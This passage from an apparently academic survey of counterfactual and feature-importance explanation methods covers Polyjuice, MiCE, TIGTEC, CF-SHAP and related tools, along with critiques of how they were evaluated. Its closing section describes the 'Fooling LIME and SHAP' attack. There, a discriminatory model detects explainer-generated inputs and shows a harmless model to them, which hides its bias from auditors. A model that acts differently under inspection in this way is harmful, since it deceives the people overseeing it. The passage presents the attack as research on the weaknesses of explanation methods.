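The results for small groups support the same conclusion. For accidents with inexperienced drivers, driving experience and then weather changed most often in the counterfactuals, and LIME gave the same ranking. For experienced drivers, FLEX ranked junction type first, while LIME gave more weight to the weather. The correlations between the group frequencies and those for the whole dataset were only 0.50 and 0.35. Each group had just five accidents, so other groups with the same driving experience might give different results.

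Among experienced drivers, 42% of the counterfactuals changed the driver's experience to another category. Keshtmand and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a possible reason and mention retesting drivers. But these changes reflect how the random forest makes predictions, and it may only have learned a chance pattern in the accident records.

### Importances for a single counterfactual

When a counterfactual changes several features, it does not show which change moved the score most. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) applies the Shapley formula to the changes, starting from the original instance. The resulting CounterShapley values add up to $f(c) - f(x)$, the counterfactual's score minus the original instance's score.

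In their example, a bank refuses a credit card to a 20-year-old with a salary of $1,200, whose score is 0.2. The bank would approve a 28-year-old with a salary of $4,000, whose score is 0.95. Salary accounts for 53.3% of the increase (about 0.40 points) and age for 46.7% (about 0.35 points). The calculation includes only the features that changed, so the number of combinations is usually small. Two changed features require four evaluations of the model, however many other features there are.

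The percentages describe the score, not the decision. Every change in an irreducible counterfactual is equally necessary, so a person who made only the 53.3% change would still not get the card.

CF-SHAP keeps the usual form of a SHAP explanation but changes the *background data*, the rows that supply SHAP's baseline values. These rows often come from the whole training set, so an applicant with a new account and no mortgage may learn how he differs from home-owners with old accounts. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the 100 most similar training rows with the opposite prediction. It also compares the applicant's value for each feature with the average in those rows to show whether the feature should go up or down. This matters because two applicants can have the same top feature but need to move it in opposite directions.

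To test this, Albini and colleagues simulated users who changed only their top few features, in the suggested directions, until the prediction flipped. They measured how far each feature had to move in percentiles, so raising income from the 40th percentile to the 55th counted as 0.15. On two credit datasets and one on wine quality, CF-SHAP flipped the prediction with smaller changes more often than SHAP with ordinary background data did, and its lead tended to grow with the number of features users could change.

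The comparison gave CF-SHAP better directions as well as better importances. Its simulated users followed directions calculated for their own case, while the others followed a general direction based on correlations in the training data. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the importances. They also show how often CF-SHAP's users needed smaller changes, but not how much smaller those changes were.

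*FIMAP* (2021), by Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, uses the shortest change that flips a model's prediction as the importance score. It trains one neural network to imitate the original model and another to produce, for each instance, a small change that flips the imitation's prediction. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, the shortest change crosses it at a right angle and alters each feature in proportion to its weight in a linear model. FIMAP should then agree with LIME, apart from the sign.

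On an artificial dataset with two continuous features, the explanations from FIMAP and LIME had an average cosine similarity of 0.936 (1 would mean identical directions). LIME took 214 seconds to explain 2,000 points. FIMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and then about a hundredth of a second to explain all of them.

Categorical features break this correspondence. In the Adult data, FIMAP flipped one prediction by raising a man's age from 36 to 40.5, adding 2.7 working hours a week and changing his race from Black to White. Whether race or age counts as the larger change depends on penalties that Chapman-Rounds and colleagues set by hand, and they leave open how to compare the two.

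All these scores make it easier to find patterns across many predictions, since the 2,000 counterfactuals behind a FLEX table are too many to read one by one. But an applicant can't work out what credit score to aim for from a change frequency of 0.76, and no single query to the model can confirm that frequency. Averaging several counterfactuals also hides which changes were made together.

Suppose one refused applicant could get a loan by changing either income and length of employment, or loan amount and term. Another could get it by changing either income and loan amount, or length of employment and term. If these are their only counterfactuals, all four features have a change frequency of 0.5 for both applicants. Yet only the first applicant could get the loan with a higher income and longer employment.

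## Choosing sentences that contradict the importance scores: Polyjuice

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) shows the SHAP importance scores for a prediction next to a few altered sentences. Because a reader can take in only a few, it selects sentences whose predictions the reader would misjudge from the scores. In these sentences, either altering low-scoring words changes the prediction or altering high-scoring words leaves it unchanged.

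### Two questions about depression

Their main example comes from a classifier that decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. The first question is "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and the second is "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" The classifier calls them duplicates with 98.2% confidence. SHAP gives "depression" in the second question a weight of 0.276, while "friend" and "help" get low weights. Wu and colleagues show three changes to the second question:

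| Change | SHAP weight of the changed words | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "friend" to "woman" | low | not duplicates |
| "in depression" to "suicidal" | high | duplicates |
| "help" to "find" | low | duplicates |

Wu and colleagues call all three sentences counterfactuals, but only the first changes the prediction. That sentence shows that a word near the bottom of the importance ranking can determine the prediction.

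The other two are just as informative. The classifier treats a suicidal friend and a depressed one as the same case, although the high weight on "depression" might suggest that it is very sensitive to what is wrong with the friend. The SHAP weight reflects the effect of masking the word, which may differ from the effect of replacing it with another.

Changing "help" to "find" did not change the prediction, which is consistent with the low weight of "help" in the ranking. But a reader could not learn from the weight alone that the classifier would match a question about helping a depressed friend with one about finding a depressed friend. This is the clearest mistake of the three, and a method that kept only examples that flip the prediction would have discarded it.

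### The generator

Polyjuice generates its sentences with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, mostly from existing datasets. The pairs include sentences that researchers had edited to change the correct answer, film reviews that crowdworkers had rewritten to reverse the sentiment, and paraphrases. Wu and colleagues left out data on duplicate questions so that they could test the generator on a task that was not in its fine-tuning data.

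They turned the pairs into 657,144 training prompts, about 3.5 per pair, with blanks in different places. Each prompt contains the original sentence, a *control code* that names the kind of change, and the altered sentence with blanks, followed by the text that fills them. The table lists the eight codes, with invented changes to the sentence "Two dogs chase the small cat".

| Control code | Example | Training pairs |
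|---|---|---|
| negation | Two dogs do not chase the small cat | 9,549 |
| quantifier | Three dogs chase the small cat | 3,462 |
| lexical (change one word) | Two dogs watch the small cat | 44,750 |
| resemantic (replace a phrase) | Two dogs sleep on the old sofa | 30,821 |
| insert | Two dogs chase the small cat at night | 20,667 |
| delete | Two dogs chase the cat | 20,167 |
| restructure (change the grammar) | The small cat flees from two dogs | 11,129 |
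| shuffle (move parts around) | The small cat chases two dogs | 13,377 |

The remaining 32,529 pairs have a ninth label, "global", which the released program does not offer.

Users can choose the code and the position of the blanks, or leave both to the program. The documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Polyjuice* (2021), gives the example "It is great for kids". With the negation code, the output includes "It is not great for kids" and "It is great for kids but not for any adults". The second sentence contains a negation but praises the product for children, so a sentiment classifier might well still label it positive.

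A fluency filter then discards any new sentence whose log-probability under GPT-2 is more than 10 points lower than the original's. Human raters judged between 76% and 86% of Polyjuice's sentences to be fluent.

The codes make the requested kind of change more likely but do not guarantee it. Wu and colleagues tried 300 prompts per code and counted a success if at least one of the top three sentences showed that change. The negation code succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 5% for a version of the generator trained without codes. The quantifier code raised the rate only from 50% to 56%. Some requests were impossible. A negation cannot be added to "a dog is embraced by a" if the only blank is at the end, and "the movie is good" has no parts to shuffle.

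Training such a generator takes a lot of paired data. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) calls the recommended 10,000 examples per control code potentially burdensome. Wu and colleagues had fewer for negation and far fewer for quantifiers. They argue that small samples are enough for these codes because the changes follow narrow patterns, such as adding "not" or "more than", though a success rate of 47% gives some reason to doubt this.

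Polyjuice produced useful sentences for the duplicate-question problem without having any pairs for it. This weakens the objection in *TIGTEC* (2023) that suitable pairs do not exist for every classification problem. A general generator is more likely to fail in a specialised field, where the changes that matter depend on knowledge it lacks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Polyjuice can miss complex or context-dependent changes.

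### Generating first and selecting later

The classifier plays no part in generating the sentences. Wu and colleagues keep generating sentences separate from selecting them because they use the same generator for several jobs that need different sentences. One job is to produce extra training data, which people then label. For this job, a sentence that keeps its original label can be as useful as one whose label changes. For a task on logical inference, labelling a sentence took a median of 10 seconds, or about 36 seconds per usable sentence after quality checks. In earlier work, people took about two minutes to write one by hand.

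Which sentences are useful as explanations depends on the importance scores the reader has already seen. A generator trained to flip the classifier's prediction would probably not have produced the sentence with "suicidal", which is interesting because the prediction stayed the same. Wu and colleagues also hope that a generator with no particular target will reveal behavior that nobody had thought to look for.

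### How the rule measures surprise

The idea of choosing surprising sentences comes from research on how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that people tend to ask for explanations of events they find abnormal or unexpected. They usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't mention the alternative.

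To apply this, Wu and colleagues need an estimate of what the reader expects, and they use the SHAP weights. If the weight of a word $t$ is $s(t)$, they assume the reader expects a change of $s(t)$ in the classifier's score when the word changes. They compare this with the observed change:

$$D(t) = \frac{1}{|G_t|+1}\left(s(t) + \sum_{\hat{x} \in G_t} \frac{|f(x) - f(\hat{x})|}{|e(\hat{x})|}\right)$$

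Here $G_t$ is the set of generated sentences that alter the word $t$, $f$ is the classifier's probability for the original prediction, and $e(\hat{x})$ is the set of words altered in the sentence $\hat{x}$. Dividing by the number of altered words splits the change in score equally among them, so if a sentence replaces "in depression", each word gets half. The extra $s(t)$ counts as one more observation that matches SHAP, which reduces the influence of a single odd sentence.

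The gap for each word is $D(t) - s(t)$. The rule selects the word with the largest positive gap, which mattered more than its weight suggested, and the word with the most negative gap, which mattered less.

The table shows worked examples for two words. The weight of "depression" comes from the real example, and the other numbers are invented. The two edits for "friend" each alter one word. For "depression", the change of 0.03 comes from a one-word edit and the change of 0.02 comes from a two-word edit, so the latter counts as 0.01.

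| | "friend" | "depression" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change (SHAP weight) | 0.02 | 0.276 |
| Changes in score | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| Calculation | (0.02 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 | (0.276 + 0.03 + 0.01) / 3 |
| Observed change | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Gap | +0.39 | −0.17 |

For a word with $n$ generated sentences, the gap is $n/(n+1)$ times the difference between the sentences' average effect and the word's SHAP weight. The gap is therefore half of the difference for a word with one sentence and 90% of it for a word with nine, so the rule favors words with more evidence.

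The last step is to choose a sentence for each word. For "friend", the rule selects the sentence with the largest change in score after subtracting the SHAP weights of all the altered words. The values are 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88 and 0.3 − 0.02 = 0.28, so the first is chosen. For "depression", the rule selects the sentence with the largest total weight after subtracting the change in score. The one-word edit gets 0.276 − 0.03 = 0.25. If "in" had a weight of 0.2, the two-word edit would get 0.476 − 0.02 = 0.46 and would be chosen instead. A reader would expect replacing two important words to have a large effect, so a small one is more surprising.

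The SHAP weight is only a rough measure of what a reader expects. When a classifier is 98.2% confident, a flip has to lower the probability by at least 0.48, which is more than the weight of "depression". Even a flip caused by changing "depression" would therefore count as a surprise, although readers of the scores would expect it. Suppose an edit to "depression" lowered the probability by 0.95 and an edit to "friend" lowered it by 0.60. The rule would select "depression", because its gap would be 0.34 and the gap for "friend" would be 0.29.

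Edits that barely change the meaning cause the opposite problem. If the generator replaced "depression" with a close synonym, anyone would expect the prediction to stay the same. The rule would still produce a large gap, because it does not account for the new word's meaning.

Expectations also differ between people, but this rule picks the same sentences for everyone who sees the same scores. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) propose that a household robot should choose the information most likely to surprise its particular user, based on a memory of their past interactions.

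### Predicting the classifier

Wu and colleagues tested their selection on 13 graduate students who had experience with model explanations. In each round, a participant saw a pair of questions, the classifier's prediction and the SHAP weights. Participants could then write up to ten altered versions of their own (they wrote six on average) and see the prediction for each. Finally, they predicted the classifier's output for six new sentences, without seeing the answers.

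Two of the six were random Polyjuice sentences, and two were picked by the selection rule. Two other graduate students wrote the last two. They had access to the classifier and were told to write sentences that would be surprising given the SHAP weights.

Participants were wrong about 45% of the sentences picked by the rule (plus or minus 6 percentage points), which is only slightly better than guessing. This was the highest error rate of the three groups. The experts' sentences also had a high error rate, but writing them for 20 question pairs took between an hour and a half and two hours.

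Nonsensical text does not explain why people failed on the sentences picked by the rule. These sentences were closer to the originals than those in the other two groups, and an independent rater thought that a native speaker had probably written 95% of them, compared with 85% of the experts' sentences. The experts had sometimes resorted to ungrammatical or meaningless text to find a surprise.

The participants seem to have done so badly because they used the SHAP ranking to decide where to look and learned little about the rest of the sentence. Of the words they altered, 84% were among the 15% with the highest SHAP weights. However, the study had no group without SHAP weights, so people might have concentrated on the same words anyway.

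Looking at the right word was not always enough to predict the model's behavior. One participant replaced "help" with "play with" and saw the model's prediction change to "not duplicates". The same participant later had to predict the effect of replacing "help" with "find". This replacement did not change the model's prediction, although the earlier result suggested that it would.

### What a high error rate means

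The selection rule picks sentences that contradict the SHAP weights the participants had just studied, so a high error rate is partly due to the test's design. If every selected sentence were a true surprise, someone who relied only on the weights would be wrong nearly every time. An error rate of 45% means either that the participants also used their own judgment or that some of the surprises were mild. The comparison with random sentences is more useful because it shows that the rule found gaps in people's knowledge that random sentences would often have missed.

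Wu and colleagues conclude that the selected sentences would add information if people saw them. This is true in a narrow sense, since a person who would have guessed wrong about a sentence would then know the right answer. But the study did not test whether seeing these sentences helps people predict the classifier's response to other sentences. Testing this would require showing the selected sentences to one group but not another, then comparing how well both groups predict the classifier's response to new sentences.

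The benefit may not be large. Knowing that "play with" changes the prediction misled the participant about "find". If a classifier behaves erratically near an instance, the rule will tend to pick the most erratic cases, which may be the least useful for predicting anything else.

A reader who saw only surprises might also conclude that importance scores are worthless. In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) measured how well such scores predict the effect of natural edits on models that answer questions about a passage. In one test, the questions compared two things, for example by asking whether two astronauts both came from Germany. The researchers changed the nationalities in the passage, recorded whether the answer ever changed, and then tried to predict this from the importance of the original nationality words. In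 a second test, they added a misleading sentence to the passage, and in a third they used misleading sentences from an earlier dataset.

| Basis for the prediction | Changed facts (50 cases) | Added sentences (50 cases) | Earlier dataset (276 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common outcome | 52% | 56% | 52% |
| The model's confidence | 64% | 66% | 58% |
| LIME | 72% | 74% | 68% |
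| SHAP | 72% | 76% | 66% |

The scores clearly carried some information, although their advantage over the model's confidence was only four or five cases in each small test. Ye and colleagues also chose each method's cut-off to give the best accuracy on those same cases, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

One of their examples resembles the sentence about the suicidal friend. A model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries, and two importance methods highlighted the word "documentary" for each film. But the model still answered "yes" after the researchers changed one or both of these words to "romance".

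In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who has only importance scores and wants to know how a model responds to small changes in one feature. They prove that for SHAP and similar methods, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing if the possible models are flexible enough, as neural networks are.

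SHAP values depend partly on the model's output for baseline values far from the instance, so two models can have the same SHAP values for an instance and respond in opposite ways to small changes in it. Any conclusion a user draws from those values about the effect of such changes will be wrong for one of the models.

The proof covers continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with enough distinct values. It shows that the scores can fail, not that they usually do, so it is consistent with the 72% that Ye and colleagues found. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering the question directly by running the model many times on altered inputs, and Polyjuice's sentences can serve as those inputs.

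### Does the explanation depend on the classifier enough?

Madsen and colleagues question whether Polyjuice reflects the model it is supposed to explain, because that model is used only to filter the sentences, not to generate them. They see this as a common problem with counterfactuals for text. Researchers often want to make models more robust as well as explain them, and a varied set of sentences can improve robustness without depending much on any particular model. Madsen and colleagues advise against using both aims to justify the same method.

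The objection does not apply to the predictions that Polyjuice displays, because they are the classifier's real outputs for the sentences shown, whereas a surrogate model's prediction may be wrong. The selection of sentences also depends on the classifier, through both the changes in score and the SHAP weights, so a different classifier would usually lead to different sentences.

But selection can only choose from the sentences the generator has produced. If Polyjuice never replaces "friend" with "woman", nobody learns that this change flips the prediction. A search guided by the classifier's score, like SEDC's, would try changes because they look likely to flip that classifier's prediction.

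In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) measured how often different methods flip a prediction. They used 1,000 inputs from a dataset of film reviews, which a classifier labelled positive or negative, and 1,000 from a dataset of questions, each paired with a sentence that may or may not contain the answer. The table compares Polyjuice with CLOSS, which uses the classifier's gradients to choose replacement words, and with a simple prompt to GPT-4-Turbo. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so lower values suggest more natural text.

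| | Polyjuice | CLOSS | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, film reviews | 35% | 96% | 88% |
| Flips, questions | 39% | 99% | 42% |
| Similarity to original, film reviews | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Similarity to original, questions | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Perplexity, film reviews | 139 | 489 | 277 |
| Perplexity, questions | 80 | 102 | 69 |

Polyjuice's sentences flipped the prediction least often and were the least similar to the originals. Polyjuice doesn't use the classifier, but that can't fully explain its results, because GPT-4-Turbo had no access to the gradients either and flipped 88% of the reviews. For the reviews, McAleese and Keane used Polyjuice's negation code, which often fails to produce a negation and can produce one that doesn't change the sentiment. For the questions, Polyjuice often returned only the question, and the researchers had to add the answer sentence back.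 GPT-4-Turbo also did badly on the questions, so access to the classifier's gradients seems to matter more for them than for the reviews.

Polyjuice's low perplexity on the reviews also calls for some caution, because McAleese and Keane measured it with GPT-2, the same model that Polyjuice uses to write and filter its sentences.

The comparison also counts every sentence that does not flip the prediction as a failure. That is reasonable for someone who wants a counterfactual, but it would make two of the three sentences about the depressed friend failures. A Polyjuice user would normally generate many sentences and then choose among them, so a low success rate slows the user down more than it lowers the quality of the chosen sentences, as long as some of the generated ones are good.

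### From single sentences to patterns

An odd response to one sentence could be an accident, so Wu and colleagues also use Polyjuice to check whether it occurs across many sentences. They studied a classifier for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither (neutral).

In one instance, the premise says that a woman is holding a baby by a window, and the hypothesis is "This woman is looking out the window". The classifier correctly labelled this neutral. Polyjuice then produced three negated hypotheses:

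| Hypothesis | Prediction |
|---|---|
| No woman is looking out the window | contradiction |
| This woman isn't looking out the window | contradiction |
| This woman is not looking out the window | neutral |

All three should be neutral, because the premise does not say where anyone is looking. Researchers already knew that contradictions in the training data for this task often contain negations, so a classifier can learn to treat a negation as a sign of contradiction. The different predictions for "isn't" and "is not" were unexpected, since the two sentences mean the same thing.

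To find out whether this was typical, Wu and colleagues generated negated hypotheses for 895 instances that the classifier had correctly labelled neutral. A program then grouped the changes into templates. For example, the change from "is reading" to "is not reading" fits a template for exactly those words and a broader one for adding "not" to any sentence. The program searches for a small set of templates that together cover most of the generated sentences, giving priority to templates that are specific and apply to many different originals.

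The difference between "isn't" and "is not" in that one instance did not hold across the whole set, where adding "not" and adding "n't" each changed the prediction to contradiction about 43% of the time. Replacing a word such as "the" or "a" at the start of a phrase with "no" changed the prediction to contradiction far more often, in 92.8% of 180 sentences. Someone who had read only the three sentences about the window might have investigated the wrong pattern.

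The 92.8% is not an error rate, because some of the changes to contradiction may be correct. If a premise leaves open whether a statement is true, it also leaves open whether it is false, so simply negating a neutral hypothesis should give another neutral one. But "No woman is looking out the window" is a stronger claim than "This woman is not looking out the window", and a premise that mentioned some other woman looking out would contradict the stronger claim. Wu and colleagues say that many of the changes are nevertheless incorrect.

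These percentages also depend on the generator. Polyjuice makes some changes more often than others, in ways that are hard to predict. For instance, in some contexts it produces negative words slightly more often than positive ones. Wu and colleagues warn that users could rely on it too much and overlook changes it rarely makes.

The result for "no" led them to look at the start of the hypothesis more generally. They replaced "This woman is" with a blank and let Polyjuice fill it. With "Two women are", the prediction stayed neutral. With "Ten women are", it became contradiction, and with "More than one person", it became entailment, meaning that the premise implies the hypothesis. The premise mentions one woman and a baby and does not say who is looking out, so all three should have been neutral.

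They then took instances where the classifier had predicted entailment and the hypothesis contained a number. Replacing the number changed the prediction in 64.7% of cases. Wu and colleagues expected it to change every time, as it did when "two women" at a bar became "three". That expectation is slightly too strict, since a premise about two women also implies that there is at least one.

When the premise did not contain the number, the rate fell to 30.2%. Given a premise about a boy and a girl looking in a shop window, the classifier accepted both that two kids were looking and that three were. The classifier correctly kept its prediction whenever Polyjuice added "at least" before the number. But when Polyjuice added "more than", the prediction changed only 52.6% of the time, although a premise about two women at a bar does not imply that there are more than two.

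## Text edits guided by importance, and importance computed from edits: MiCE and LIME-LLM

MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing) uses importance scores to decide which words to rewrite and keeps rewriting until the classifier's prediction flips, whereas Polyjuice writes its sentences without using the classifier. LIME-LLM instead has a language model rewrite parts of the instance first, then computes importance scores from the classifier's outputs for the rewritten texts.

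### MiCE

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, wanted to explain why a model made one prediction rather than a specific alternative. In one of their examples, a model reads a letter and is asked how Ann and her children will travel. It answers "by train", because the writer plans to meet them "at the train station". To explain why the answer was not "on foot", MiCE changes the phrase to "at your home on foot", which changes the model's answer. Explaining why it was not "by car" would require a different edit.

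The edits come from T5, a language model that fills gaps in text. Ross and colleagues first train it on texts from the classifier's own task:

1. For each word, compute the gradient of the classifier's score for the text's label, which shows how strongly the score reacts to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the word.
2. Mask the words with the largest gradients. The share masked varies at random between 20% and 55%.
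3. Put the label in front of the masked text and train T5 to restore the missing words.

T5 thus learns what kind of wording goes with each label in the positions most important for the classifier's output. To explain a prediction, MiCE masks the important words of the instance, puts the *other* label in front, and has T5 fill in the masked parts.

MiCE also needs a setting for how much of the text to mask, because the prediction may not flip if too little is masked, and masking too much makes the edit needlessly large. It finds this share by binary search between 0% and 55%, trying a smaller share after a flip and a larger one after a failure. It tries four shares and generates 15 texts for each. If none of these 60 texts flips the prediction, a beam search keeps the three that came closest and edits each again in the same way, for up to three rounds in total. Editing a film review of average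 length takes about 15 seconds. MiCE needs access to the classifier's internals to compute gradients, so it does not work on a black box.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews, newsgroup posts and RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. They measured edit size as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. For fluency, they divided a language model's prediction error on the edited text by its error on the original, so a ratio of 1 means the two are equally fluent. They also trained a version of T5 with randomly placed masks.

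| Dataset | Masks | Flip rate | Size of edit | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | gradient | 100% | 17.3% | 0.981 |
| Film reviews | random | 100% | 25.7% | 0.958 |
| Newsgroups | gradient | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.968 |
| Newsgroups | random | 96.8% | 37.8% | 0.928 |
| RACE | gradient | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.981 |
| RACE | random | 79.9% | 44.0% | 0.953 |

Using importance made the edits about a quarter to a third smaller, but it substantially changed the flip rate only on RACE. Ross and colleagues describe this as a test of the masks used in training, so it doesn't isolate how much the gradients help during the search. The search is effective even without labels. When T5 never saw a label, in training or afterwards, MiCE still flipped the prediction for 99.4% of the film reviews, but it had to change 36.9% of the words.

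An edit that changes a sixth of a review can be hard to learn from. In one case, MiCE changed "timeless music" to "timeless sex" along with many other edits, and a reader can't tell which changes were needed to flip the prediction. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of an edit might have been enough, so MiCE's edits may include unnecessary changes, whereas SEDC's sets of words are irreducible.

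The shortest edits are more useful. One review praised a film's "outstanding acting abilities" and ended with "7/10". Changing the rating to "4/10" made the prediction negative, even though all the praise remained. In the 902 reviews where MiCE changed at most 5% of the words, Ross and colleagues found that it edited ratings far more often than their frequency would suggest. An importance ranking might also have put "7/10" first, but it would not have shown that a lower rating could outweigh the rest of the review.

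MiCE can also add text, whereas importance methods can only score words already there. To test this, Ross and colleagues planted a flaw in a RACE model. In 10% of the training passages, they put "It is interesting to note that" in front of the sentence containing the correct answer, so that the model would learn to rely on the phrase. The flawed model had the same accuracy as the normal model, 84%, but 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained part of the phrase. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for the normal model, because T5 could have picked up the phrase from its own training texts if they also contained it.

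### TIGTEC

*TIGTEC*, the 2023 method mentioned earlier for its criticism of Polyjuice, makes smaller edits by replacing one word at a time. It ranks the words by SHAP values or by attention, the weights that some neural networks use when combining information from different words. It then masks each of the top four words in turn. A model of the same type as BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from their context, suggests 50 substitutes for each. *TIGTEC* scores every resulting text $x'$ by its cost

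$$-p(y' \mid x') + \alpha\, d(x, x')$$

where $p(y' \mid x')$ is the classifier's probability for the desired class, $d$ measures how far the meaning has moved from the original, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The search continues from the cheapest text found so far, even if that text comes from an earlier step. With two classes, it accepts a text once the probability reaches 0.65. For a review that began "this was a great film", replacing "great" with "dreadful" was enough.

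On 1,000 short film reviews, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Flip rate | Size of edit | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 99.6% | 18.0% | 81.1% |
| CLOSS | 97.3% | 2.3% | 95.4% |
| TIGTEC with attention | 98.2% | 4.2% | 96.8% |
| TIGTEC with SHAP | 92.7% | 4.5% | 96.1% |

The attention version also used a word-filling model trained on film reviews, so the table does not show that attention is a better guide than SHAP. In a separate comparison made while tuning the settings, the two did about equally well. Attention flipped 96.2% of predictions with edits of 4.2%, and SHAP flipped 95.6% with edits of 4.4%. Choosing words at random still flipped 92.0%, but with edits of 9.4%. Using importance to choose the words mainly made the edits smaller, as it did for MiCE on film reviews.

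### Important words in a prompt

After the comparison that included Polyjuice and GPT-4-Turbo, McAleese and Keane recommended combining the fluency of large language models with the reliability of methods that use gradients. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) do something similar with importance scores in *FitCF*. They rank the words of a text by importance to a BERT classifier. They then give a language model the text, its category and the top words, and prompt it to make minimal changes that alter the category.

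They call this basic version ZeroCF. An earlier method prompted the language model itself to list the important words. When Wang and colleagues tried that on news articles with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the list included words that were not in the article in 64.5% of cases.

FitCF adds worked examples to the language model's prompt. To make them, it picks typical texts from different parts of the dataset, edits them with ZeroCF, and keeps the edits that flip BERT's prediction. For news articles, the flip rate was 94% to 96% with Llama 3 8B and between 39% and 77% with the much larger Qwen2.5 72B, depending on the importance method. For film reviews, it was at least 89% with every model.

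However, Wang and colleagues identified these flips by asking the language model that had written each edit, not BERT, whether the original and edited texts belonged to different categories. They counted a "yes" as a flip. The flip rates therefore describe a different model from the one the important words describe. Wang and colleagues argue that the models classify about equally well, but on the news articles BERT was 93% accurate and the language models were between 72% and 81% accurate.

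Removing the important words made little difference to most results. With Qwen2.5 72B on news articles, the flip rate fell by 2 to 4.5 percentage points for three of the four importance methods. For the fourth, which uses plain gradients, it fell from 77% to 41.5%. On film reviews, it never fell by more than 2.5 points. Halving the number of worked examples had a larger effect, reducing the flip rate on news articles to 18% or less with every importance method.

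Wang and colleagues also report that more faithful importance scores lead to better counterfactuals. They base this on comparing rankings of only four importance methods, and two such rankings would agree perfectly by chance once in 24 times. The faithfulness measure that matched on news articles was also not among those that matched best on film reviews.

In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits the text, and the classifier being explained is run on every edit. If the prediction doesn't flip, the language model gets feedback and tries again. The feedback may be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words, or a critique that the language model writes itself. The table gives the flip rates for a BERT classifier when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits. Each example in SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, has two sentences, and either can be edited.

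| Feedback | Film reviews | News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 99.6% | 89.0% | 58.0% | 64.2% |
| Important words (SHAP) | 99.6% | 86.0% | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| Important words (LIME) | 99.6% | 85.2% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Written critique | 99.6% | 90.0% | 56.6% | 68.0% |

Important words helped no more here than a single number for the classifier's confidence. With two other language models, neither was consistently better. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from tests with random and unimportant words that pointing to the right words matters. Both findings can be true, since pointing to the wrong words may do harm even if the right ones add little.

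### Flips at low-ranked words

A search that starts with the important words can stop before it finds an equally good edit elsewhere that flips the prediction. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The food was cheap and tasty" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Deleting "tasty" lowers the score to 0.60, and deleting "cheap" raises it slightly to 0.92. A guided search masks "tasty", fills in "bland", gets a score of 0.15 and stops. It never tries "overpriced and tasty", which is also classified as negative, with a score of 0.40.

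The results above suggest that such alternatives are common. TIGTEC flipped 92% of predictions with randomly chosen words. Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE with people who rewrote 76 film reviews to reverse the sentiment. Both flipped the classifier's prediction every time, but MiCE edited only about 30% of the words the people changed.

This hardly matters to someone who needs one short counterfactual, but it matters more to someone checking a classifier for unexpected behavior, because a flip at a top-ranked word mostly confirms what the ranking already suggested. Polyjuice's selection rule favors flips that the ranking did not suggest.

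In short texts, a search could try replacing every word. The reviews in the TIGTEC tests had 57 words or word fragments on average, so testing 50 substitutes for each would take 2,850 queries, fewer than LIME makes by default. To replace words in pairs, the search would still need to rank them by importance.

### Text unlike the training data

Guided searches inherit a weakness of the importance rankings they use. LIME's texts, with about half their words removed, are unlike the training data, so the classifier's output for them may be as uninformative as the network's output was for points off the spiral. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) raised this problem for methods that erase a single word, and proposed averaging the model's output over plausible substitutes for that word instead.

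The severity of the problem depends on the model and on how much text is removed. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found that deleting one word barely reduced the accuracy of BERT-based classifiers. But *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that texts with several important words erased or masked often fell outside the normal range of inputs for a version of Google's Gemma trained to follow instructions. The texts stayed within that range when another model wrote replacements for those words. However, according to *Noiser* (2025), replacing even a single word can produce input unlike the training data.

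Someone who wants to hide what a model does can exploit the difference. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how, using tables rather than text. They combined three models. The first was openly discriminatory and, for criminal defendants in the COMPAS data, predicted high risk for every African American and low risk for everyone else. The second was harmless and used only a meaningless extra column. The third was a detector that had learned to tell real rows from the perturbed rows that LIME or SHAP generates:

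$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the discriminatory model and $\psi$ is the harmless one. Real defendants get the discriminatory decision, while LIME and SHAP mostly receive outputs from the harmless model. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and its coefficient for the meaningless column went from 0 to 0.42.

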